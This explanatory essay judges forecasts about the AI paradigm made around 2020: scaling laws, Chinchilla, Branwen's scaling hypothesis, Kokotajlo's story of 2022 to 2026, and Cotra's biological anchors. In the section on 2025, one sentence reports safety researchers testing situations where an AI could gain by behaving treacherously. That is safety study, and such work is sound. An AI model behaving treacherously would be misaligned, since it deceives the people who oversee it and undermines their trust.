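# How forecasts of the dominant AI paradigm made around 2020 fared

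## AI in 2020, AI in 2026 and how a forecast is graded

Around 2020, researchers, forecasters and companies disagreed about which technical approach would lead artificial intelligence (AI), how people would give AI systems their objectives, and which applications would come first. Some expected agents trained by reward in games and simulations to lead. Others expected a large collection of specialised services, or expected progress to stall without new ideas. Some argued that most of the remaining progress would come from making language models bigger. As of December 2026, the leading approach is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and then adapt to many tasks. To grade the old forecasts against that outcome, a reader needs to know how these systems learn, what forecasters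 could see in 2020, and what counts as a correct forecast.

### How AI systems learn

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters so that the network's output scores better on some measure, and training methods differ mainly in where that measure comes from.

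In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of predicting pneumonia. An algorithm takes the records of patients with and without the disease and finds the relationship between record and diagnosis that produces the fewest errors. This works well where labelled examples are plentiful, but labels cost money, and a model trained on one hospital's cases may fail at another.

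Self-supervised learning gets its answers from the data, with no human labels. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in blanks; Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, illustrate the task with the sentence "I like ___ sprouts". OpenAI's GPT models predict the next token instead. Ippolito and Diaz (2026), in *Large Language Model Applications*, trace that task to 1951, when the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess English text letter by letter in order to measure how predictable it was. Their lecture also gives the formula behind it. The probability of a whole passage is a product of next-token probabilities:

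P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, and training increases the product on text that people wrote. Any text can be used, so there is about as much training data as there is writing.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that earn more reward. The feedback indicates whether an action was good or bad, but not what the right action would have been. An early example in the same lecture is a telephone dialogue system from 2002, which earned +1 when it met a caller's request exactly and −1 otherwise. It learned to let the caller lead at first and take more control only when it had to ask a question again, a strategy that beat the hand-designed ones. In games, the reward is for winning, and an agent can practise against copies of itself,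 which is called self-play.

The transformer is a neural network design from 2017. It estimates how much one token bears on the other for every pair in a passage. Dhar illustrates this with two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, one ending "because it was wet" and the other "because it was tired". A reader knows that "it" is the road in the first and the chicken in the second, and comparing pairs of tokens lets a transformer pick up the same cue. A passage twice as long has four times as many pairs to compare, but modern chips can run the calculations in parallel, which allowed researchers to train much larger models than before.

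Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict its data. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters for a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that fine-tuning usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. This requirement explains much of what people expected from language models at the time.

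### The field at the start of 2020

Some of the most spectacular recent results came from games. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game in which players have incomplete information about their opponents. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that they trained the system for ten months using existing RL techniques and self-play, on batches of about two million game frames every two seconds. They wrote that more capable AI systems would increasingly face the game's difficulties, such as long time horizons and hidden information. The same year DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a top professional at the strategy game StarCraft II. Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019), in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, included this result in their list of human-level milestones, but warned against over-interpreting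 the list because success at one highly specific task is not evidence of success at others.

Image recognition was mature and relied mostly on supervised learning. Perrault and colleagues date the first better-than-human score on the standard ImageNet test to 2015, though the human score came from one person labelling pictures. By July 2019, a well-equipped team could train a large image classifier in about 88 seconds. Less than two years earlier, it took three hours.

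AI systems were also improving quickly at language tasks. GLUE, a set of nine language tests, appeared in May 2018, and by June 2019 machines had passed the non-expert human score. A harder set, SuperGLUE, followed in May 2019, and within five months Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on it against a human baseline of 89.8. But Sam Bowman, whose group developed both tests, told the AI Index that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way".

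Nearly all of this rested on fine-tuning. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt tasks straight from a prompt, but it did them badly. Brown and colleagues report that it scored 4% on a set of factual questions and trailed the best systems by more than 35 points on a test of conversational question answering. In early 2020 there was therefore good evidence that pretraining was a useful first step towards building many specialised models, but little evidence that one model could perform well across tasks without fine-tuning.

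Investors had put more into self-driving cars than into any other use of AI. Perrault and colleagues count $7.7 billion over the preceding year, 9.9% of the global total, against $4.7 billion for drugs and cancer therapy. California had licensed more than 50 companies to test self-driving cars on its roads in 2018. But confidence was already slipping. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) noted that Daimler's chief executive had announced a "reality check" on the technology in November 2019. Brooks also wrote that he had predicted no big AI milestones for the period, "and indeed there were none achieved".

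### From GPT-3 to the systems of December 2026

Five months later, OpenAI's *Language models are few-shot learners* (28 May 2020) introduced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, and its training was otherwise much like GPT-2's. People could use it in a new way, called few-shot prompting, in which a user wrote an instruction and some worked examples (typically 10 to 100) and the model continued the pattern with no change to its parameters. GPT-3 scored 85 on the conversational test where GPT-2 had scored 55. On a trivia test it reached 71.2%, which equalled or beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. It did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

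In a press statement about *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which he co-wrote, Dario Amodei said that the ability to learn from a prompt "emerged" from a model built to be ten times larger. Bommasani and colleagues went further and called it a property that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". "Nor anticipated" is too strong. Few people outside that line of work had seen much reason to expect it, but Brown and colleagues had noted that prediction error fell smoothly as models grew, reasoned that this ability might grow as well, and trained GPT-3 to test the idea.

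Opinion remained divided after GPT-3. Sebastian Ruder's *ML and NLP Research Highlights of 2020* gave larger language models and few-shot learning two of its ten places, though he admitted that the review leaned towards his own interests. He also listed the drawbacks of GPT-3's approach, which needed a huge model, could use only as much information as fitted in its context window, and relied on hand-written prompts. Reinforcement learning had its own successes that year. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a long-standing Atari test, and MuZero mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. TechTarget's *AI trends in 2020 marked by expectation shift and GPT-3* quoted one analyst who expected GPT-3 to "burst into the public mind" and another who said that AI had not made its promised impact on most industries.

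By August 2021 Bommasani and colleagues were describing a "paradigm shift". Almost all the best language systems now started from one of a few pretrained models, and researchers were applying transformers to images, speech, protein sequences and even RL. The wider public noticed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot was built on a descendant of GPT-3 and further trained on people's judgements of its answers. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which is an LLM trained with RL to work through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own, R1, in January 2025. People still dispute whether reasoning models vindicate those who had bet on RL. During 2025 developers also turned LLMs into agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Anthropic's Claude Code,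 for instance, edits files and runs programs on a user's computer.

In December 2026 the strongest public systems are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. In November 2026 the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second to Fable in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

### What a paradigm forecast is

The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. Dhar summarizes it as a set of theories and methods that a community accepts as a guide to inquiry, and finds four paradigms in AI so far. Expert systems, from the late 1960s to the late 1980s, used rules that specialists wrote down. Machine learning then learned rules from curated examples, and deep learning worked from raw images, sound and text. The fourth paradigm is the general pretrained model. Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar progression,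 in which people specify less at each step and applications share more. Machine learning gave many applications the same algorithm, deep learning gave them the same network design, and pretraining now gives them the same model.

The two accounts are largely compatible, but they leave unclear whether pretrained models count as deep learning or as its replacement. Dhar sets pretrained models apart from deep learning. Bommasani and colleagues also see a new paradigm, but they stress that its ingredients, deep neural networks and self-supervised learning, had existed for decades. So a person who said in 2020 that deep learning would remain dominant and a person who said that something new would replace it could both cite ChatGPT as evidence that they were right.

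Such claims are easier to check if a paradigm is defined more narrowly, as the combination of model type, training method and source of learning signal that most leading AI systems share at a given time. OpenAI Five and GPT-3 were both deep learning systems, but they differed in training method and source of signal. OpenAI Five learned from the game through self-play, while GPT-3, a transformer, learned from human writing by predicting tokens. The leading models of 2026 keep GPT-3's pretraining and add RL, with a signal that comes partly from people's preferences and partly from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

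A paradigm forecast is a claim made in advance about one or more of those three parts. It is a type of structural forecast, which concerns the form a technology will take, including how it gets its objectives and what people use it for. Most numerical AI forecasts are not structural. In August 2019 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether a single language model would average 90% or more on SuperGLUE by May 2020, and the median answer in the AI Index was a 90% chance. A person could answer that question correctly without having a view on whether language models would come to dominate AI.

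### The grading rule

Each forecast gets separate grades for direction, mechanism and date. The direction grade depends on whether the field moved towards the kind of system or use that the forecaster named. The mechanism grade depends on whether it got there by the route, or for the reason, that the forecaster gave. The date grade depends on whether it happened when the forecaster said it would, and stays open if that date is still in the future. All grades are based on the forecast's original wording, and any part that no outcome could contradict is too vague to grade.

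A forecaster in March 2020 might have written, "By the end of 2023 the best-known AI product will be a program that people talk to in ordinary language. It will have learned to talk in simulated worlds, where agents earn reward for cooperating." The direction and date are right, because ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The mechanism is wrong, because ChatGPT learned its language from text that people had written. RL did play a part in finishing ChatGPT, but the reward came from human opinions of its answers, not from cooperation in simulated worlds. Without its second sentence, the forecast would have no mechanism to grade. If it had read only "AI will become much more conversational", it would be too vague to grade on direction, date or mechanism. A single overall mark would group this forecaster, who was wrong about the mechanism, with someone who foresaw pretraining on text but was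 wrong about the date, expecting it to take until 2040.

"Around 2020" means 2019 to 2021. This period starts in the year of GPT-2 and OpenAI Five and ends before ChatGPT made the outcome look obvious. The month of a forecast matters because GPT-3 was released midway through the period, so a forecast that favored language models deserves more credit if it was made in 2019 than in 2021.

One earlier document qualifies because Brooks still stood by it in January 2020. He published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, complaining that pundits took no responsibility for being right or wrong. Two years later he reviewed the list, added six comments and republished the tables with the predictions and dates unchanged. The list is also easier to grade than most forecasts of the period because its entries carry labels such as NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML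 ("not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050).

The list also shows why forecasts have to be graded on their original wording. In 2018, and again in 2020, Brooks gave the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city as NET 2022. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) gives it as NET 2021, which looks like a copying slip. Another change matters more. The 2018 list expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning", NET 2023 and BY 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts LLMs as that next big thing, though he readily concedes that he "had no idea it would be LLMs". His summary of the prediction leaves out "beyond deep learning", and LLMs are deep learning. However, he had told a commenter under the original post that the techniques would stay and that a "new poster child" would take over the hype.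 That comment is fair evidence of what the forecast meant because he made it at the time, unlike a paraphrase written after the outcome.

What counts as the predicted outcome can change over time, as can the wording of a forecast. Brooks now uses the label "hemming and hawing" for results that only resemble what people promised, such as Waymo's taxis, which drive without anyone at the wheel but get instructions from remote staff when they are stuck. In his 2019 comment on the taxi prediction, he ruled out remote operation, so the taxis can be judged by a standard set at the time.

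A NET date is wrong only if the event happens earlier, so getting one right shows caution rather than knowledge of when the event will happen. Brooks gave NET 2032 for people on Mars using cargo landed there beforehand. He now thinks that date was wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark it "not wrong" in 2032.

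## The forecast that larger language models would become general

One group of forecasters around 2020 expected a simple network, trained to predict text, to gain more and more general abilities as developers made it larger, without anyone designing those abilities in. They called this the scaling hypothesis. Most of the case for it comes from three texts published in 2020. In January a team at OpenAI published formulas for how prediction improves with scale. The GPT-3 paper followed in May, and the essayist Gwern Branwen drew far bolder conclusions from both. The three texts forecast different things, and their forecasts were not equally accurate.

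### A formula for prediction error

Researchers measure a language model by its loss, which shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. A loss of 1.73 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%.

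Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded how the loss changed. When the model was the best size for the budget and there was plenty of text, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the amount of training computation, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same fraction, here 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by 11%, a hundred times by 21% and a thousand times by 29%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the computation. With ten times the computation, a model's loss would fall from 1.73 to 1.54, and the typical probability it gave to the right token would rise from about 18% to 21%.

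A tenfold increase in computation therefore reduced the loss only modestly, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote plainly that returns diminish. But the trend was strikingly regular. It held while training computation varied by a factor of 100 million, and changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect. A developer could therefore estimate the loss of a very large model from cheap experiments on small ones. GPT-3 was the first big test. Brown and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to the trend for two more orders of magnitude of computation, although they thought they could perhaps detect a slight bend.

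Kaplan and colleagues forecast much less about ability. They expected larger models to perform better and to learn more from each token, but did not predict few-shot prompting, conversation or reasoning. They wrote that researchers still had to test whether a lower loss improved results on useful tasks, and that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in what a model could do. They also had no theory of why the formula held, so it was hard to know when to trust it.

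### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with more computation can enlarge the model or train it on more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that most of the extra computation should go into size. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation, so a hundred times the computation called for about 29 times the parameters but 3.5 times the text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers built GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher on the same assumption, with between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

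Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that all of these models were too big for the amount of text they had seen. The team trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance in three ways. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of computation. They also fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model within each, which produced a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Lastly they fitted a formula to all the results:

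L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No model can get below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and for too little training text.

The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and those for text were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, so model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. The table uses 0.50 for both.

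| Increase in training computation | Kaplan and colleagues: parameters | Kaplan and colleagues: text | Hoffmann and colleagues: parameters | Hoffmann and colleagues: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

To test this, the team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. This result is better evidence than the curve fits because the team predicted it and then checked the prediction at full scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024),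 a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and re-examined the third method's estimates and confidence intervals, but that dispute does not affect the comparison with Gopher.

Kaplan and colleagues' mistake came largely from how they scheduled the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the parameters. Developers gradually reduce this rate on a schedule planned around the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some of their losses from partway through. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a model measured partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. Short runs therefore looked less effective than they were, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of training text. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also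 very small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas could not all be right. Loss also depends on the amount of training text, D, and falls as D^−0.095. If the amount of text grows as slowly as they advised, the lowest loss it allows falls more slowly than the loss their main formula predicts, so the formula eventually predicts a loss lower than the text allows. They estimated that this would happen near 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day) and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of about ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used several thousand petaflop/s-days only months later.

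Growing the text faster nearly removes the contradiction. If text grows as C^0.5, the loss it allows falls as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 of the main formula. This calculation is rough because it mixes fits from two papers, but it suggests that the predicted breakdown had more to do with growing the text too slowly than with any limit of language models.

The corrected rule is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with only one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. Developers now often go far past 20 on purpose, because a small model with extra training costs less to run. The rule minimizes loss for a given training budget and doesn't count the cost of running the model afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues correctly predicted that loss would keep falling with scale, but they were wrong that most of the added compute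 should go into making models larger.

### From prediction to general intelligence

Brown and colleagues were more cautious in the GPT-3 paper than its reputation suggests. They concluded that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems, but wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They reasoned that training to predict the next token treats every token as equally important and turns every task into a prediction problem, although a useful assistant might need to take actions towards a goal. Another reason was that a model trained only on text lacks experience of the physical world. The possible remedies they listed were learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and adding other kinds of data such as images.

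Brown and colleagues forecast that prediction alone would not be enough. Today's leading models, which add reinforcement learning to prediction, are close to what they had in mind, so they were right about both the direction and the mechanism. But they listed several promising ideas without dating or ranking them, which is much easier to get right than a single bet.

Branwen (2020) forecast in *The scaling hypothesis* that larger language models would become general. He has revised the essay since, so only some passages can safely count as forecasts from 2020. In the "strong" version of the hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that scales well, they can train ever larger copies and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Branwen contrasted this with a "weak" version that he attributed to DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers still have to invent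 the right algorithm for each part of the mind, one at a time.

Branwen's argument starts from what a model must learn to predict text well. He measured error in bits per character, which is the same idea as loss but with base-2 logarithms. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning words and how they go together brings it to about 2. The remaining errors are rare and hard to fix. A model that writes "he" for a woman called Janelle makes a mistake any reader would notice, but learning to avoid such mistakes improves the average by less than 0.02 bits. People manage about 0.7 bits per character. Branwen argued that a model could match people only by learning about causes, common sense and human motives, because avoiding the last errors depends on that knowledge.

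He admitted that he had never found this argument convincing by itself, because learning to predict text well enough might take more text than exists, or models might stall at a mediocre level. He changed his mind after GPT-3 because he had expected the returns from scaling to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, and at 175 billion they were not.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also contains a numerical forecast. Branwen put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and calculated that a thousand times more computation would lower the loss to about 1.24. He then asked what new abilities this further fall of roughly 30% would bring, given how much the earlier fall of about half had brought. He answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody else who did.

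This comparison seems to mix units. The figure for GPT-2 uses base-2 logarithms, while the formula behind the other two uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by a quarter, not by half. The correction helps Branwen's case, because if a fall of a quarter was enough to produce few-shot learning, he had more reason than he realised to expect large changes from another fall of similar size.

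Branwen was wrong about how companies would react. He thought Google and DeepMind had the money, hardware and people but did not believe in scaling, and that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an "arms race". In late October 2020 he noted that nobody had trained a model close to GPT-3's size. The essay now has the editor's note "Roughly, yes", dated 2025, beside a question about whether GPT-3 would lead to a race to build enormous systems combining text, images and planning. A reader who sees only the question and the note could easily think Branwen had predicted this race, when he had argued it was unlikely.

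He repeated the mistake in May 2022, when he wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that he expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and its rivals rushed to follow. He has since called the forecast his "most important wrong prediction".

Branwen was right about the general direction of the technology, as large pretrained networks did become the basis of general systems. He made the forecast when he thought most researchers dismissed the idea. It is less clear whether he was right about the mechanism, because developers added other kinds of training to prediction, and people disagree about how much of the result came from scale. His only statement about timing, that the 2020s "should be quite interesting", is too vague to assess.

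### Whether a lower loss brings useful ability

Sceptics replied that a falling loss might not lead to anything people cared about. Gary Marcus objected to deep learning as a whole, but others objected more narrowly to scaling. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires reading the whole passage. Critics quoted by Brown and colleagues had noticed that doubling a model's size improved the score by only 1.5%, and concluded that expanding hardware and data was "not the path forward".

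GPT-3 raised the record on that test from 68% to 76% without any examples, and to 86% when given some. The examples were fill-in-the-blank sentences, which showed that the answer had to be a single word. That hint added about ten points to GPT-3's score but lowered the smallest model's by almost twenty. Larger models were better at using instructions, which nobody could have learned from a loss figure alone. GPT-3 still did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, which supported the sceptics.

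After GPT-3, *larger language models may disappoint you* gave a broader version of the reply. It predicted that people would make "wonderful new things" with larger models, and accepted that such models might one day form part of a general AI. But it said they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. It predicted that they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it".

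This forecast was wrong about what language models would become, since reasoning models and coding agents are both built on them. A defender could argue that the post was about making models larger, and that developers got these results by adding reinforcement learning. That is a fair point about the mechanism, which is still disputed, but the claim that little would come of reasoning in these models was wrong either way.

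Lukas Finnveden took a more measured approach in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020). He projected how larger models would do from the test scores that the GPT-3 paper had reported for eight models of different sizes. He put the scores on a common scale, where 0 was the score from guessing and 1 was the best possible score. On a test with four options per question, for example, guessing gets 25%, so 70% counts as 0.6. He then plotted these scores against loss and extended the trends. Scores on most tests improved smoothly and in similar ways as loss fell, but scores on a few, including arithmetic, did not.

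Finnveden (2023) later collected the post with two follow-ups that checked its projections, one against Google's PaLM and the other against PaLM-2 and GPT-4. To estimate how much computation a given score would need, he had to convert the score to a loss and then the loss to computation, and Chinchilla had changed the second conversion. A commenter on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compared the curves from the old and new scaling laws by eye and estimated that 10^25 operations would now achieve what 10^27 would have achieved under the old laws. If that is roughly right, a forecaster could have been correct about how ability depends on loss and still have overestimated the computation needed by a factor of about a hundred.

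Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) supports the general method with a broader study. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 families, which differed in training computation by a factor of 100,000. Overall scores on two large collections of tests rose fairly smoothly with scale, along an S-shaped curve that is slow at first, then steep, then slow again near the maximum score. This suggests that lower loss is related to ability. But overall scores are averages, which can rise smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly, and the early part of an S-curve is little help in predicting how quickly a model will get through the last part.

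Test results are also a poor guide to what people will use. In Branwen's account, ChatGPT was a somewhat improved InstructGPT (a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions) with a more convenient web page. He did not expect it to become so popular, and he thinks nobody at OpenAI did either. ChatGPT brought language models to the wider public in large part because of changes that no scaling law measures. The sceptics were right that the loss curve could not predict useful products, although they wrongly expected new abilities to stop appearing.

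### What 2026 Looks Like

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to describe what the curves left out. In August 2021, after GPT-3 but more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the previous years had gone as he described. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) compares the story with what happened.

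The story's 2022 entry opens with "GPT-3 is finally obsolete". Large companies have models trained on images and video as well as text, which they fine-tune to answer questions or hold conversations. The chatbots are "fun to talk to but erratic". This described the kind of product that appeared at the end of that year well, but he was early on images, since ChatGPT worked only with text when it came out.

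Of 2023, he wrote, "The hype is insane now," and he predicted that companies would be earning back their training costs within about a year. He expected the largest models to have around half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Collier counts the financial predictions as a success because training costs did pass $100 million and OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. The parameter count is harder to check because the leading companies stopped publishing the sizes of their models.

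Kokotajlo's story was least accurate about 2024. He wrote "We don't see anything substantially bigger", but companies did train some bigger models. He expected the chip shortage to ease as new factories opened, but most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse. The United States and China did struggle over chips, as he predicted, but that began in 2022. He also expected political groups to use AI for propaganda on a large scale. He now thinks he basically got that wrong, though he says the true amount is hard to measure.

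One of his figures from that year, about 5 × 10^25 operations for the largest training run, matched Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024. That is almost sixty times the computation at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their original scaling laws to fail.

He was too pessimistic about reasoning. In his forecast for 2024, models write notes to themselves before answering, but this "doesn't work nearly as well as hoped" and they wander off into nonsense. OpenAI's o1 showed that year that training a model to reason at length could work well.

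**2025.** He predicted, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore." Companies would instead work on making models "run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs" before they answered. He used "bureaucracy" to mean several copies of a model with different jobs, some calling on others or checking their work. He told Collier that people would now call this an agent framework.

The forecast was right about the direction, and few people were predicting it in 2021. Developers did begin to spend far more computation on letting models think before they answered. But they also trained bigger models, so running longer did not replace scaling in the way the story suggests. He was only partly right about the mechanism. The note-writing he had played down turned out to matter a great deal, and in o1 it took place inside one model, with no bureaucracy around it.

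Kokotajlo was also wrong about how models would be trained. In his story, companies build a large pretrained model into a bureaucracy and train the whole system with reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. By 2025 it plays as well as human experts. A Diplomacy program called Cicero appeared three years earlier than that, but it did well only when its opponents didn't know it was an AI. Developers instead made the agents of 2025 by training language models on mathematics, programming and web research, in environments built for the purpose. Kokotajlo had correctly expected language models to be combined with the methods behind game-playing agents, but he now says he imagined the combination too literally.

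The 2025 chapter also contains a smaller successful forecast. Safety researchers set up situations where an AI could gain by behaving treacherously, get confusing results and argue about what they mean. Collier says this happened a lot that year. For the falling cost of training, he borrowed mostly from Ajeya Cotra's model, which used computing power to estimate when AI would transform the world.

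The last chapter, set in 2026, begins "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned," and Kokotajlo and Collier agree that it has. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots, and he now puts the number in the billions. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, because their training on games would make that easy. They mostly do not. Processing moving images is expensive, and he admits that he never worked out whether such a feature would pay for itself. A large part of the chapter describes the internet splitting into separate political territories with their own AI systems, which has not happened.

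Over the five years, the story was right about the main direction, often right to within a year or two about dates, and weaker on mechanisms. Its worst misses were about factories, politics and the media, where knowing how language models work was little help. Kokotajlo says he simply asked what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. When the story came out, people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him it seemed about right. Much of the apparent foresight was an ordinary expectation among a small number of people who worked on these models, and most forecasters at the time were not asking them.

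## The forecast of a date from computing power

The training costs in Kokotajlo's story came mostly from a model that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone would be able to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Scaling laws alone don't give the amount of computation this would take, so Cotra estimated it from biology, mainly the human brain, and then worked out when a developer could afford it. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

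It is too early to judge that date, but her inputs and her assumption about method can already be compared with what has happened since.

### The computation needed

Cotra guessed that the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because human designs are cruder than nature's. The large neural networks of 2020 had a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, which implied about 3 × 10^14 parameters for a model of this size. She then estimated the training computation with a formula:

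training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per second the model does when it runs at human speed, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months or years for learning a new profession.

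H was her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. She added three more anchors that don't depend on brain size in the same way, and gave each of the six a weight.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Somewhat over 1,000 times the computation a brain does by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
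| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

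The evolution figure comes from multiplying 10^16 seconds of animal history by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 operations per animal per second. The last number is small because Cotra thought the average ancestor was about as intelligent as a nematode worm.

### From computation to a date

The rest of the model consists of three trends. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the values Cotra chose for them. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double about every two years until about 2040, and its growth would slow as a single run approached 1% of a large country's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

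A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these fit together. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so with prices falling, a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10^26 in 2025. Better algorithms would by then have cut the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^33, which is 13 million times what a billion dollars would buy. The three trends together shrink this gap by a factor of 2.6 a year, so it would close in about 17 years, around 2042. The full model's median is later because it includes anchors that require more computation, allows spending growth to slow, and assumes that if none of the anchors is right, the date falls after this century. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the full model's result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

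### The forecast that deep learning would be enough

Cotra's date depended on a forecast about the paradigm. She gave about a 90% chance that the architectures and algorithms of 2020 would be sufficient, given enough computation and data, and about an 80% chance that they would need no more computation than the long-horizon anchor. She argued that simple training methods had already produced many useful skills, including language, and that the most obvious missing skill, learning new things quickly, might appear once models were large enough. She didn't claim that nobody would find a better method.

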